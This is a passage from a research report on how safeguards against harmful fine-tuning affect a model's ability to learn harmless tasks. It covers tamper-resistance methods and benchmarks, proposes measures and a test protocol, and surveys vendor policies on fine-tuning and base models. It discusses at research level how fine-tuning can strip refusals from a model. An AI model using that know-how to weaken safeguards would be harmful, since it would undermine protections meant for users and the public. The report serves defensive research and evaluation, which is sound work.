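A direct comparison of the updates gave a similar result. The update from harmful training generally overlapped most with the update from mathematics. The team had expected it to overlap most with the update from alignment, since harmful training and alignment affect safety in opposite ways.

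These tests rule out a clean division along the directions the team examined, but partial separation remains possible. WSR-Tune uses different directions, taken from the model's activity on safety examples. Kim and colleagues found that, with ordinary freezing, the protected part contained 32% of the model's activity on new safety examples and 29% of its activity on new mathematics data. With WSR-Tune, it contained 53% and 36%. WSR-Tune therefore protects safety more selectively, but it still covers over a third of the model's activity on mathematics. The overlap might be greater for toxicology or vaccine research, which neither team tested.

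### When the safety data contradicts the task

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, analysed two constraints mathematically. One mixes safety data into training by minimizing the error on the new task plus $\lambda$ times the error on the safety data. They define the capability gap $G_f$ as the model's error on the new task minus the lowest possible error, and prove that

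$$G_f \le \lambda \sum_{x} \hat{D}(x)\, \text{KL}\left(\hat{\mu}(x)\,\|\,\mu_f(x)\right)$$

The sum runs over prompts $x$ that occur in both the safety data and the task data. $\hat{D}(x)$ is how often $x$ occurs in the safety data. $\hat{\mu}(x)$ and $\mu_f(x)$ are the answers to $x$ in the safety data and the task data, and the KL divergence measures how much they differ.

If the two datasets share no prompts, the sum is zero and the safety data causes no loss on the fine-tuning task. Fine-tuning on school mathematics comes close to this case. But if a toxicology laboratory wants answers about lethal doses and the safety data teaches the model to refuse the same questions, the bound allows a large loss, which increases with the weight $\lambda$ on safety.

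The zero-loss case assumes that the model can represent both sets of answers perfectly. Taken literally, the formula also counts only identical prompts. Chen and colleagues extend the idea to prompts on similar subjects, which is plausible because a model generalizes between them.

The other constraint keeps the weights $\theta$ within a distance $\epsilon$ of the aligned weights $\theta_s$. The safety gap $G_s$, defined like $G_f$ but for the original safety data, then satisfies

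$$G_s(\theta) \le G_s(\theta_s) + L\,\epsilon$$

where $L$ measures how quickly the error on safety data can change near $\theta_s$. A smaller $\epsilon$ gives a stronger guarantee of safety but leaves less room to learn. The team's separate bound on capability doesn't capture this cost. It promises an improvement that doesn't depend on $\epsilon$, which can't be right when $\epsilon$ is close to zero, because a model that can't move can't improve.

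All of these results are upper bounds on the loss. They don't prove that any loss must occur, so the word "fundamental" in the title is stronger than the theorems justify.

The experiments fit the theory. The team trained a Llama-2-7B base model on Orca, a set of general instructions that stood in for safety data. Later training on code, which has little in common with Orca, left the smallest capability gap, while training on the similar Alpaca instructions left a larger one. Staying close to the original weights limited learning more than mixing in the old data did. However, the team measured prediction error on general instructions, not refusals or accuracy, so the experiments don't show how much capability is lost under a real safety constraint.

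### Stability against plasticity in legal models

Continual learning is the study of models that developers update repeatedly. Its central problem is the trade-off between stability (keeping old abilities and safeguards) and plasticity (learning new things).

In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off on seven Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with up to 80 billion parameters. They trained the models on legal or medical data mixed with general examples, then used 28 benchmarks to test how well the models kept their earlier abilities and habits. The usual benchmarks missed much of the damage. After legal training, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model improved slightly on general knowledge and instruction following but became 16.4% worse on tests in several languages.

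After supervised fine-tuning, Gemma models complied with incomplete requests 55% less often and refused them more often, but preference training made Llama models about 7% less likely to refuse unsafe requests.

The team then tried two ways to protect old abilities in the medium-sized models. Merging blends the fine-tuned weights with the original ones, and LoRA restricts how the weights can change, more strongly at lower ranks. With both methods, stronger restriction preserved more of the old abilities but reduced the gain on legal tasks, and no setting avoided this trade-off.

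Both methods restrict the whole model, without distinguishing changes that cause forgetting from changes that teach law. Thede and colleagues suggest that more targeted restrictions might do better. WSR-Tune is one such restriction, and its results on mathematics give the idea some support. Changing the data was less reliable. When Thede and colleagues replaced the legal data with general instructions, the model retained some abilities better and others worse.

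### When one round of training hinders the next

Too much training in one round can also reduce what a model gains from the next. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on worked mathematics solutions, saved copies after 2 and 32 passes through the data, and then trained both copies further with reinforcement learning.

| Before reinforcement learning | 2 passes | 32 passes |
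|---|---|---|
| Error on the training data | 0.111 | 0.002 |
| Accuracy on MATH-500 (%) | 15.2 | 15.8 |
| Extra problems solved with several attempts (points) | 15.3 | 11.2 |
| Entropy of the next token | 0.184 | 0.024 |

The version with 32 passes looked slightly better, but it gained much less from reinforcement learning, both on tasks like those it had trained on and on different ones. It had low entropy, meaning it put nearly all its probability on one next token, so its attempts at a problem varied less and reinforcement learning had less variety to select from. Its gradients were also larger, yet its weights moved less, possibly because successive adjustments partly cancelled out.

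Liu and colleagues repaired such models by blending them with the base model, typically in equal parts, and resetting the neurons most responsible for the overconfidence. They report that this consistently restored the gains from reinforcement learning. In CapTrack, moving back towards the original model reduced what the model had just learned, but here it improved what the model could learn next. A constraint could therefore lower accuracy on the current task but leave the model easier to adapt later, and a test of a single update would miss this. Blending with a base model might also weaken refusals, because the base model never learned to refuse.

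Thirty-two passes through the data is extreme for ordinary fine-tuning, but some safety training is also long. The plain safety training in the *Antibody* experiments made 20 passes. It is unclear whether long safety training causes the same rigidity, because Liu's team trained only on the skill they wanted to improve.

### Many updates to the same model

A company that maintains a model for years might add new legal material, patch a safety problem, unlearn a customer's records and then add more legal material. It might also have to repeat the unlearning, because later harmless training can bring removed knowledge back. CapTrack covers only one or two stages of training, and neither it nor Liu's experiments alternate safety updates or unlearning requests with new subject matter. Their results therefore don't show whether the losses from successive updates add up, level off or partly cancel.

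Losses could accumulate as safety patches are added. Suppose each patch freezes 10% of a model's coefficients. Ten patches that freeze the same coefficients would leave 90% trainable, while ten that each freeze a different 10% would leave none. The overlap between patches would then matter more than the loss from any one of them.

A limit on distance raises a similar problem. If every update must stay within $\epsilon$ of the previous version, the model can be as far as $n\epsilon$ from the original after $n$ updates, and the guarantee for the original safeguards weakens with each update. If every update must stay within $\epsilon$ of the original, the guarantee holds, but all future learning must fit in the same small region. A hospital that fine-tunes its model for one more speciality might never reach the edge of that region, but one that adds a speciality every year eventually could.

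## How should a loss of fine-tunability be measured?

Researchers should fine-tune the protected model and an undefended control on the same harmless task, then compare four things: how much each model improves, the gap between their final scores, how much data each needs to reach the same score, and how much of its earlier abilities and safeguards each retains. Any one of these measures can mislead alone. The two newest toolkits for testing tamper resistance, TamperBench and TamperTest, don't measure how well a model learns harmless tasks.

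### Four measures

Let $S_U(n)$ and $S_P(n)$ be the scores of the undefended and protected models on the new task after fine-tuning on $n$ examples. Their scores before fine-tuning are $S_U(0)$ and $S_P(0)$.

The gain is the improvement that fine-tuning brings. For either model $M$, it is

$$G_M = S_M(n) - S_M(0)$$

The final gap is the difference in fine-tuning accuracy between the two models:

$$D = S_U(n) - S_P(n)$$

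The data ratio compares how much training each model needs. If $n_M(s)$ is the smallest number of examples with which model $M$ reaches a score of $s$, then

$$R(s) = \frac{n_P(s)}{n_U(s)}$$

The same formula works for training steps, but extra steps on the same examples take only computing time, while extra examples may take a specialist weeks to label. If the protected model never reaches $s$, the researcher can report only that the ratio exceeds the largest amount tested.

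Retention is the share of an old ability or safeguard that survives fine-tuning:

$$Q_M = \frac{A_M(n) - c}{A_M(0) - c}$$

Here $A_M$ is the model's score on a test unrelated to the new task, and $c$ is the score expected from guessing. Subtracting $c$ matters for multiple-choice tests. A model that falls from 62% to 50% on four-option questions keeps 81% of its score but only 68% of its margin above the 25% expected from guessing. For refusals, $A_M$ can be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, with $c$ set to zero.

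The first three measures closely resemble those used in older research on transfer, where a program uses experience from one task to learn another. *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Taylor and Stone, 2009) surveys work that used five measures: the head start on the new task, the final performance, the total reward collected during learning, the ratio of total rewards with and without transfer, and the time needed to reach a chosen score. None of these covers what the learner forgets, so a test of fine-tunability also needs to measure retention.

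A model that learns little usually forgets little, so a defence that blocks learning can appear to preserve old abilities well. Researchers should also compare retention once both models have reached the same score on the new task. They should report the raw scores too, because a model that lost most of its general ability before fine-tuning could get a perfect $Q$ by keeping all of what remained.

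### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A hospital fine-tunes two versions of a model on 2,000 labelled reports.

| | Undefended | Protected |
|---|---|---|
| Score before fine-tuning | 60 | 52 |
| Score after fine-tuning | 75 | 68 |
| Gain | 15 | 16 |

The protected model gains more but finishes 7 points lower. A developer who reported only the gain could say that the safeguard had slightly improved fine-tunability. A critic who reported only the final scores could say that it had damaged the model's ability to learn. The following identity resolves the disagreement:

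$$D = \left[S_U(0) - S_P(0)\right] + \left[G_U - G_P\right]$$

In the example, $7 = 8 + (15 - 16)$. The safeguard lowered the model's score by 8 points before the hospital fine-tuned it, and fine-tuning narrowed the gap by one point. The final gap therefore comes from lost starting ability, and nothing in these scores suggests slower learning. The developer should look for a way to restore that ability, perhaps with some general training after the safety stage. If both models had started at 60 and the protected one had finished at 68, the whole gap would come from weaker learning, and the developer would probably have to change the safeguard.

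The extra point of gain doesn't show that the protected model learns better, since it may only be recovering ability it had lost. Which model did better also depends on the scale. The undefended model removed a larger share of its initial error (37.5% of 40 points) than the protected model did (33.3% of 48 points).

Reporting gains as percentages of the starting score exaggerates in the other direction. *Understanding the Transfer Limits of Vision Foundation Models* (Huang, Wang et al., 2026) measured improvement in models for prostate scans by dividing it by a reference model's score. If each model's own starting score is the reference, the 16-point gains in the example become 25% for the undefended model and 31% for the protected one, which started lower. A safeguard that lowered the starting score further would make the same gain look even larger. The safest choice is to report gains in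 points, along with both starting scores.

Suppose the hospital then labels more reports, and the protected model reaches 75 after 6,000. The data ratio is $R(75) = 3$. This sounds like slow learning, but it need not be, because the protected model had 23 points to gain and the undefended one had 15. The answer depends on what the undefended model does with the same 6,000 reports:

- If it reaches 82, the gap is still 7 points. Both models gained the same amount from the extra data, and the protected model needs three times as much only because it started lower.
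- If it reaches 77, the gap has shrunk to 2 points, and the protected model is catching up.
- If it reaches 85, the gap has grown to 10 points. The protected model is learning less from each new batch of reports, which is a loss of fine-tunability in the strict sense.

The importance of the ratio also depends on the user. Emory's radiologists had a commercial model label their training reports, so labeling 4,000 more might cost them little. Users working on a language with few written texts, or a disease with a few hundred known patients, may not be able to get the extra data, and would then be left with the full 7-point loss.

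### A protocol for a fair test

Each step below prevents a particular error, and most published tests of defences omit several of them.

1. Build two controls. The first is the undefended control, without which nobody can judge the size of a gain, as in TAR's economics test. The second gets the same extra training on neutral data, so that the researcher doesn't blame the safeguard for an effect of longer training.
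2. Choose the tasks before training anything, and grade them from far to near. For a biosecurity safeguard, they might be meeting summaries, economics, cell biology and vaccine research. The developer could grade them by the share of each dataset that its own filter for dangerous material would flag. This prevents a good result on summaries from passing for a good result on vaccines. Each task also needs some hard questions, since toxicity filters did little damage on easy ones.
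3. Search for the best training settings separately for each model, with the same number of trials. A shared learning rate may suit one model and not the other. The search should use a separate validation set, because choosing settings by their test scores rewards lucky runs.
4. Train on at least three amounts of data, and test the models several times during each run. A single amount can't distinguish a model that learns slowly from one that has reached its limit.
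5. Repeat every run with different random seeds, which change the order of the examples and any randomly set starting values. Otherwise chance can create or hide a small loss.
6. Use both full fine-tuning and LoRA. Some defences react very differently to the two, as SEAM did when harmful training with LoRA caused much less collapse. A hospital that uses LoRA needs a LoRA result, and a company that trains all the parameters needs the other one.
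7. Test reinforcement learning as well as supervised fine-tuning, since a model can do well at one and badly at the other.
8. Afterwards, retest general abilities and safeguards, and count how often each model refuses harmless questions. This catches a model that has learned its new job at the expense of everything else.

The developer should also search for good settings for the defence itself. Hossain and colleagues did this for Booster and one version of TAR, each on three models. In five of the six cases, the tuned defence reduced general ability less than the default one. For TAR on the Llama-3-8B base model, tuning cut the loss on MMLU-Pro from 13 points to 7. Testing a method with default settings can therefore show damage that a careful developer would have avoided.

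For small models, researchers can also measure how much pretraining helps by training the same design on the new task from random weights. When Huang and colleagues did this with their prostate models, the fine-tuned model scored 0.634 on one classification task and the model trained from scratch scored 0.620. Because pretraining barely helped on that task, a safeguard could not have removed much of its benefit, and a test that used only such tasks would make any safeguard look harmless.

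### How many runs are enough?

If a model's score varies from seed to seed with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and the researcher trains each model $k$ times, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

$$\text{SE} = \sigma \sqrt{\frac{2}{k}}$$

The margin of error is roughly twice the standard error of the difference between the two models' average scores. The largest standard deviation reported in the comparison of Vaccine, Booster and RepNoise is 1.2 points. With that much variation, five runs of each model give a margin of about 1.5 points, and reducing it to one point takes about 12 runs of each. A single run of each gives a margin of 3.4 points, which is larger than many reported losses.

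More seeds don't remove the error from having few test questions. Both models should answer the same questions so that the researcher can compare them question by question, and the test should be as long as the budget allows.

The number of runs grows quickly. Two models, four tasks and two tuning methods make 16 combinations. If each combination gets 20 trials to find good settings and then 15 runs (five seeds at each of three data sizes), the total is 560 runs. The neutral-data control adds 280 more, and these counts don't include reinforcement learning.

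### Why reinforcement learning needs its own test

Testing supervised fine-tuning alone would cost less, but its results often fail to predict the results of reinforcement learning, as Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) found in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*. They trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, first on worked solutions and then with reinforcement learning, and tested them on seven mathematics benchmarks. In one experiment with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the score after supervised training explained only 43% of the variation in the score after reinforcement learning.

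The scores before and after reinforcement learning can move in opposite directions. Training for eight passes through the same worked solutions instead of two raised the first score but lowered the second. With Qwen3, more supervised examples raised the first score substantially but left the second unchanged.

Two other measurements predicted the final result better. One was the model's error on worked solutions that it had not trained on, which rises when a model memorizes its training data. The other was pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

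$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

Two models can both score 20% with one attempt per problem but score very differently with 64. If the first always solves the same fifth of the problems and never solves the rest, it still scores 20%. If the second has a 20% chance on every problem, it solves practically all of them. The reinforcement learning method that Kang and colleagues used makes progress on a problem only when at least one attempt succeeds, so it can teach the second model a great deal and the first almost nothing.

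A safeguard could turn the second kind of model into the first. Long training on a narrow set of refusals might make a model's answers less varied, as 32 passes through mathematics solutions did in experiments by Liu's team. The single-attempt score might not change, and supervised fine-tuning might still work. Researchers should therefore record pass@k for the protected model and its control before reinforcement learning starts. They should also continue the training until both models stop improving, because the model that improves faster at first doesn't always reach the higher final score.

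### What TamperBench and TamperTest record

TamperBench covers 21 models and nine threats. Two of the threats are fine-tuning on harmless text, one with all the parameters and the other with LoRA. The toolkit already meets several of the protocol's requirements. It includes undefended models, runs 40 trials to find the best settings for nearly every combination of model and threat, and tests general ability before and after.

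But on its harmless runs, which use 1,350 passages from books, Hossain and colleagues score only the model's refusals and its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, so these runs don't measure learning. Even with harmless data, they search for the settings that leave the model most harmful, as long as MMLU-Pro accuracy falls by no more than a tenth. A hospital would look for the settings that teach the task best, and these may be quite different. Someone would therefore have to repeat the search, not just add a task score to the existing results.

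The toolkit provides evidence that MMLU-Pro is a reasonable stand-in for several other abilities when measuring retention. When MMLU-Pro fell by at least 10%, tests of instruction following, conversation, mathematics and one kind of coding fell by as much in 79% to 89% of cases. LAB-Bench, which tests the skills of biology researchers, did not follow MMLU-Pro at all. The main experiments measure retention only with MMLU-Pro, so they could miss a near-domain loss from a biosecurity safeguard. Their MMLU-Pro score also has a standard error of about 2 points, because it is based on 560 questions.

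Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, follow a model through training instead of comparing only the start and the end. They train each model on hostile data for 500 steps and test it every 100 steps. Safety is the model's error rate on the WMDP biology questions, and capability is its average accuracy on MMLU, TruthfulQA and ARC. The tamper resistance integral adds up their product over the $T$ training steps:

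$$\text{TRI} = \int_0^T \text{Safety}(t) \times \text{Capability}(t)\, dt$$

The published values are all below 1, so they are evidently averages per step. Multiplying the two scores at each step prevents a model from scoring well by being safe at one step and capable at another.

Of the eleven models, Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini scored highest, at 0.358, and a TAR model scored lowest, at 0.145 (the text of the paper gives 0.161). The TAR model averaged 0.917 for safety and 0.144 for capability. A safety score of 0.917 means it answered about 8% of the biology questions correctly, whereas guessing would get about 25% right. Many of its replies were probably not valid answers, which fits the formatting failures in TamperBench. The fault that lowered its capability may therefore also explain part of its apparent safety.

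TamperTest doesn't measure harmless learning either. Its capability score shows how much general ability a model retains under hostile training. A model that could not learn anything would keep its starting scores throughout. If those were 0.70 for safety and 0.55 for capability, its integral would be 0.385, higher than that of any of the eleven models. A defence designed to maximize this number could therefore produce a model that users such as hospitals could not adapt.

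The comparison between defended and undefended models is also inexact, because the three defended models are versions of Llama 3 8B while the undefended baseline is the later Llama 3.1 8B. The best defended model scored 0.321 and the baseline scored 0.316, but the test used 100 questions per benchmark and one learning rate for every model, so the difference means little.

Testing along the whole training path is still a good idea, and it would work just as well with harmless data. The average gap between the two models over the first $N$ examples is

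$$\bar{D} = \frac{1}{N} \int_0^N \left[S_U(n) - S_P(n)\right] dn$$

This would show when a protected model catches up only at the end. But it combines lost starting ability with slower learning, so it should only supplement the four measures. The condition-number ratio used for immunized image models is even less suitable as a substitute, since it estimates training speed rather than the result.

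### Can a cheap prediction replace the full test?

Hundreds of training runs take a lot of computing time, so researchers have tried to predict the result of fine-tuning from a short trial. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple statistical model that estimates the final score from 14 features of the dataset, such as its size and share of near-duplicates, and 10 features of a 100-step trial run, such as how steadily the error falls. A trial took about eight minutes on average, compared with roughly three GPU-hours for a full run. At three GPU-hours each, the 560 runs above would take about 1,700 GPU-hours.

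The team fitted the predictor separately for each of three models, using results from completed LoRA runs.

| Model | Completed runs | Typical error (points) | Predictions within 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Over 1,300 | 1.47 | 95.1% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 400 | 5.02 | 73.3% |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 450 | 3.75 | 74.6% |

These errors are small enough for the predictions to help a company avoid runs likely to end with poor results, which were common in the experiments. Only 44% of the Qwen2.5-7B test runs finished with more than 50% on MMLU. But the errors are too large for measuring how much a safeguard reduces fine-tunability, because the final gap is the difference between two predictions. If the two errors are independent, the typical error of the gap is $\sqrt{2}$ times that of a single prediction, or 2.1 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 7.1 for Llama-3-8B. The Llama-3-8B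 error is as large as the gap in the worked example.

TuneAhead also needs new completed runs for each substantially different base model, and a protected model may well count as one. Two of its most influential features were the steadiness of the error during the trial and the flatness of the error surface. Several defences deliberately change how the error behaves in early training, so a predictor fitted on ordinary models could misjudge a protected one. Collecting 400 runs to refit it would take more compute than most direct comparisons. The main experiments also predicted MMLU scores after training on various instruction datasets, which is closer to measuring general ability than how well a model learns a new speciality, although the paper also reports good predictions for a summarizing task.

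A longer trial may not help much. Luo, Wang and Tang (2026), in *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction*, divide the prediction error after a trial of $c$ steps into two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(c) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{int}} + \mathcal{V}_{\text{opt}}(c), \qquad \mathcal{V}_{\text{opt}}(c) \approx b\,c^{-\alpha}$$

The first part would remain however long the trial ran. The second shrinks as the trial gets longer, at a rate that depends on $\alpha$, and $b$ is a constant. Halving the second part takes twice as many steps when $\alpha$ is 1 and 16 times as many when $\alpha$ is 0.25. The formula is an approximation, and the theory behind it covers only the later, more regular part of training.

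The team checked the pattern with 1,500 runs for each task and trial length. For judging film reviews (SST-2), a few steps were enough to predict the result. For school mathematics (GSM8K), progress often stalled for a long time before the model improved, so short trials gave unstable predictions. A defence could cause a similar delay in a task that is normally easy to predict. If harmless training caused a brief spike in error, like the one that attacks caused in an early version of TAR, a model that would eventually have learned the task well might do badly in a 100-step trial.

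Predictions made without any fine-tuning are less accurate still. Zeng and colleagues combined five measurements of each pretrained model, including its error in predicting missing passages and its scores with worked examples in the prompt. The combined predictor chose the wrong model in about a quarter of pairs. To be sure of including the best model, they had to keep the seven or eight that it ranked highest. It is therefore useful for drawing up a shortlist, but not for deciding whether a safeguard has lowered a model's score after fine-tuning by two points.

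Predictions that take little compute can still reduce the computing time needed to search for training settings. In the main TuneAhead test, a rule that continued only the runs predicted to reach 55% saved 58% of the computing time and kept 94.5% of the runs that did reach 55%. A researcher who uses such a rule should check a random sample of the rejected runs for both models. Otherwise, the rule might discard the settings that suit a protected model that improves slowly at first, and the researcher would then measure a loss that the rule had caused.

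## How do AI companies treat customization in practice?

Companies differ in how much they let customers modify their models. OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service and says that newer models have reduced the need for it. Amazon sells access to partly trained models, arguing that finished ones are hard to adapt. Its customers report large gains from customization, but those results don't show whether earlier versions of a model learn better than finished ones. Microsoft released Phi-4 without its base version, and its staff cited safety guidelines as the reason. Anthropic offers approved organizations a version of one of its most advanced models with different safeguards.

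### OpenAI's withdrawal

In August 2024, OpenAI launched fine-tuning for GPT-4o as a way to make the model more accurate in a customer's own application. The launch announcement, OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024), now carries a notice that the company is winding the platform down. OpenAI is ending self-serve fine-tuning, in which customers start training jobs themselves, in three steps:

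| Date | Who loses the ability to start new training |
|---|---|
| May 7, 2026 | Organizations that had never fine-tuned a model on the platform |
| July 2, 2026 | Organizations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days |
| January 6, 2027 | All remaining customers |

Customers can keep using a model they have trained until OpenAI shuts down the model it was built on. OpenAI's list of planned shutdowns, *Deprecations*, set October 23, 2026 as the end date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini will stop working on January 14, 2027. A customer who fine-tunes GPT-4.1 just before the January 6 deadline will be able to use the result for little more than a week, unless OpenAI agrees to provide dedicated capacity after the shutdown.

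OpenAI gave three months' notice of the January shutdowns. The company promises in its policy to give at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. The schedule gives no reason for the shorter notice.

In the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a developer wrote that o4-mini was the only model that supported reinforcement fine-tuning. If so, customers lost that method in October, before the deadline for new training jobs.

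Emory's radiologists avoided this problem by choosing an open-weight model. They used GPT-4o to label their training reports, and OpenAI will shut that model down, but the hospital can keep running its fine-tuned Gemma as long as it has suitable hardware.

### Does better prompting replace fine-tuning?

Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, quotes the email in which OpenAI explained its decision to developers. The company wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 were "much better at following instructions and formats than prior models". It added that prompting had become cheaper and faster, so it was seeing "fewer use cases that require fine-tuning".

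None of the quoted passages mentions safety. Closing the service will stop customers from weakening a model's refusals through further training, but that doesn't show that safety was OpenAI's motive. On the company's forum, one customer in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* guessed that OpenAI wanted to save money, and another developer guessed that it was short of computing power.

OpenAI's explanation is plausible for tasks where the prompt contains the necessary facts. In the Emory study, GPT-4o did about as well without fine-tuning as Gemma did with it, so a hospital that cared only about accuracy could have skipped the training. But a better model on OpenAI's servers would not solve the privacy problem.

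The explanation is less convincing for specialist reasoning. OpenAI's guide *Model optimization* recommends preference training for matters such as the tone of chat messages, and reinforcement fine-tuning for complex specialist tasks such as medical diagnosis. Better instruction following could largely replace preference training. It would help less with specialist tasks if the model lacks the required skill or knowledge, although newer models may also be better at medicine.

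Other companies interpret the demand for fine-tuning differently. Sawers quotes Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems, as saying that a few specialist companies train models more than ever, while most developers now improve the prompts, tools and tests around a model. Sawers wrote the article for Tessl, which sells products for the second kind of work.

Thinking Machines Lab, whose Tinker service trains models for customers, gives another explanation in *One Year of Tinker* (2026). It argues that the customization market was small because no platform was versatile, reliable, fast and cheap enough. Each company's explanation suits its own business, and the quoted parts of OpenAI's email contain no figures on how demand has changed.

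Some large providers still allow fine-tuning despite the withdrawal. In May 2026, Sawers noted that business customers could still fine-tune Google's Gemini models through Google's cloud and Anthropic's Claude models through Amazon's. But the withdrawal shows that a model's fine-tunability matters little to customers if its owner won't let them train it.

### Amazon's case for starting earlier

Amazon lets customers start customizing its Nova models before training is finished. *Introducing Amazon Nova Forge*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business AWS, describes a service that offers checkpoints from the end of pretraining, mid-training and post-training. AWS argues that supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning come too late, because finished models are "difficult to steer to specific domains of interest".

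The launch post also warns against continuing a model's pretraining on a company's own data alone, since the model may forget its general abilities. Nova Forge therefore lets customers mix their data with Amazon's training data at every stage. The current product page, AWS's *Your Data, Optimized Models for your business at lower costs*, matches each checkpoint to a kind of data:

| Starting point | Suitable data | How AWS describes the learning |
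|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | Large amounts of unlabelled material | The model is at its peak for learning new fields |
| After mid-training | Moderate amounts of unlabelled material | The model learns less readily, with a more cautious learning rate |
| After post-training | Labelled examples or a way to score answers | The model learns how to respond to particular kinds of request |

These are recommendations rather than strict rules. A customer can also use labelled examples on an earlier checkpoint, for instance.

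Two effects could explain why a later checkpoint learns less. Its earlier training may have made it harder to change, which would be a loss of fine-tunability. Or Amazon may be using a lower learning rate to protect what the model already knows. AWS says the model's readiness to learn in mid-training is "not set as high", which suggests that the learning rate accounts for at least part of the difference. A customer could reduce that part by raising the rate, but the model might then forget more.

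Some independent research supports the general idea, including Shadow-FT, GIFT and the learning-rate experiments by Yano's team. But the gains were often only a point or two, and none of the experiments used Amazon's models.

Starting early also leaves more work, because the customer's version still needs post-training. A fair comparison would include the cost of that training and measure how much of the specialist knowledge remained afterward.

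### What Amazon's customers report

The results on AWS's product page come from customers. GlobalFoundries, a chip manufacturer, customized Nova 2 Lite in two stages to work with its private code. The company says its version beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 20 percentage points at producing equivalent function calls and by 16 points at writing new code.

This is evidence that customization can matter even when strong general models are available, at least for private material those models have never seen. It doesn't show that an early checkpoint was necessary, because the statement omits where the two stages began and how an ordinary fine-tuned model scored. The statement also leaves out how Claude would have done with the relevant code in its prompt.

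Nimbus Therapeutics, a drug developer, reports that its version of Nova 2 Lite beat Sonnet 4 by 20% to 50% at predicting the properties of molecules. It also matched or exceeded several specialized neural networks on the same tasks. Nimbus used supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning, which AWS says in its launch post come too late. The result suggests that these methods can adapt a model to a technical field, though starting earlier might have worked better.

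A third example uses Alibaba's Qwen3-14B rather than Nova. Fine-tuning the model on 86,000 rows of data for the energy company Exowatt raised its macro-F1 score on 2,000 held-out answers from 0.415 to above the scores of two Claude baselines. AWS now offers this kind of conventional fine-tuning for several open-weight models alongside Nova Forge.

To test its claim, Amazon could train all three Nova checkpoints on the same customer data, with the best learning rate it finds for each, and complete any missing post-training. The final scores would show whether starting from an earlier checkpoint helped. Amazon would also need a broad set of general tests to measure what each version had forgotten. AWS says that mixing in its own data significantly reduces forgetting, but in the CapTrack experiments, models trained on data that included general examples still lost some abilities, and common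 benchmarks did not detect those losses.

### Adjustable safeguards and Reddit's moderators

According to AWS, Nova Forge customers can also adjust some of the model's safeguards to suit their business, including its content-moderation settings and how it handles sensitive material. A company that reviews abusive posts needs a model that can read and classify them, while a children's education company might want the same model to avoid such material.

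Reddit uses Nova Forge for moderation. On AWS's product page, Reddit's chief technology officer, Chris Slowe, says the company is replacing several specialized models with a single, more accurate one. He gives no accuracy figures and doesn't mention the adjustable settings. His statement shows that Reddit considers a customized Nova model useful for moderation, but not whether changing the safeguards helped.

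The type of safeguard determines how much such settings can achieve. If a model recognizes abuse but refuses to discuss it, relaxing the refusals may be enough. If the developer removed abusive text before pretraining, the model may be worse at recognizing abuse, as in the toxicity-filter experiments by Longpre's team. Changing a setting would not supply the missing knowledge, so the customer would have to train the model on examples of abuse, and even the earliest checkpoint would start at a disadvantage.

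Adjustable settings are easier to offer on a hosted service. Customers train Nova models on one AWS service and run them on another, so Amazon can limit which settings they change and end their access.

### Who releases base models?

Some developers of open-weight models release the base model, which has not had safety training or other post-training. Users can then fine-tune it themselves, and researchers can measure the effects of the training it lacks. A base model is available for Olmo 3 but not for Qwen 3 32B.

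In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) compared base and instruction-tuned models on their knowledge of population statistics. Base versions were available for five of the six models: Mistral 7B, two sizes of Llama 3, Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek 7B. They had to leave out the sixth, Microsoft's Phi-4, and wrote, citing Microsoft's technical report, that the company had not released its base model because of safety concerns.

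Microsoft's own staff gave a similar reason, but less definitely. In *Base model*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the user mrfakename asked whether the company planned to release the base version. A Microsoft representative replied that "safety guidelines" made this difficult, since a model without post-training "can say unwanted things", and added that there were no final plans but "we are trying". When mrfakename asked the same about the smaller Phi-4-mini in another discussion, Microsoft said it had no plan to release the base model and gave no reason.

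Safety data made up a small part of the training that turned the base model into Phi-4. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes supervised training on about 8 billion tokens, including mathematics, code, conversation and safety data, followed by two rounds of preference training. Safety examples and examples meant to reduce invented answers together made up 3,000 of about 250,000 preference pairs in the first round (1.2%) and 43,842 of about 842,000 in the second (5.2%).

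Microsoft withheld the base model of Phi-4, which has had no post-training, for safety or anything else. A user who wants a version with fewer fixed habits of style therefore cannot get one, even if they do not object to the refusals. Researchers also cannot run Shadow-FT or GIFT on Phi-4, because both methods require the base weights.

Phi-4's base version might be less useful for this purpose than most, because it may already have some of the habits that post-training usually adds. Another user in the Hugging Face discussion argued that Phi-4 has no real base model, because so much of its pretraining text came from other models and already resembled instruction data. Abdin and colleagues report that 40% of the pretraining tokens were synthetic and another 15% came from rewritten web pages. They also say that synthetic text is typically closer to the kind of output they want from the finished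 model.

Withholding the base model prevents people from using it directly to produce offensive or dangerous text, but does much less to stop someone willing to fine-tune the refusals out of the released version. As a compromise, Nova Forge lets approved or paying customers train an early checkpoint without the developer publishing it.

### Vetting users instead of retraining the model

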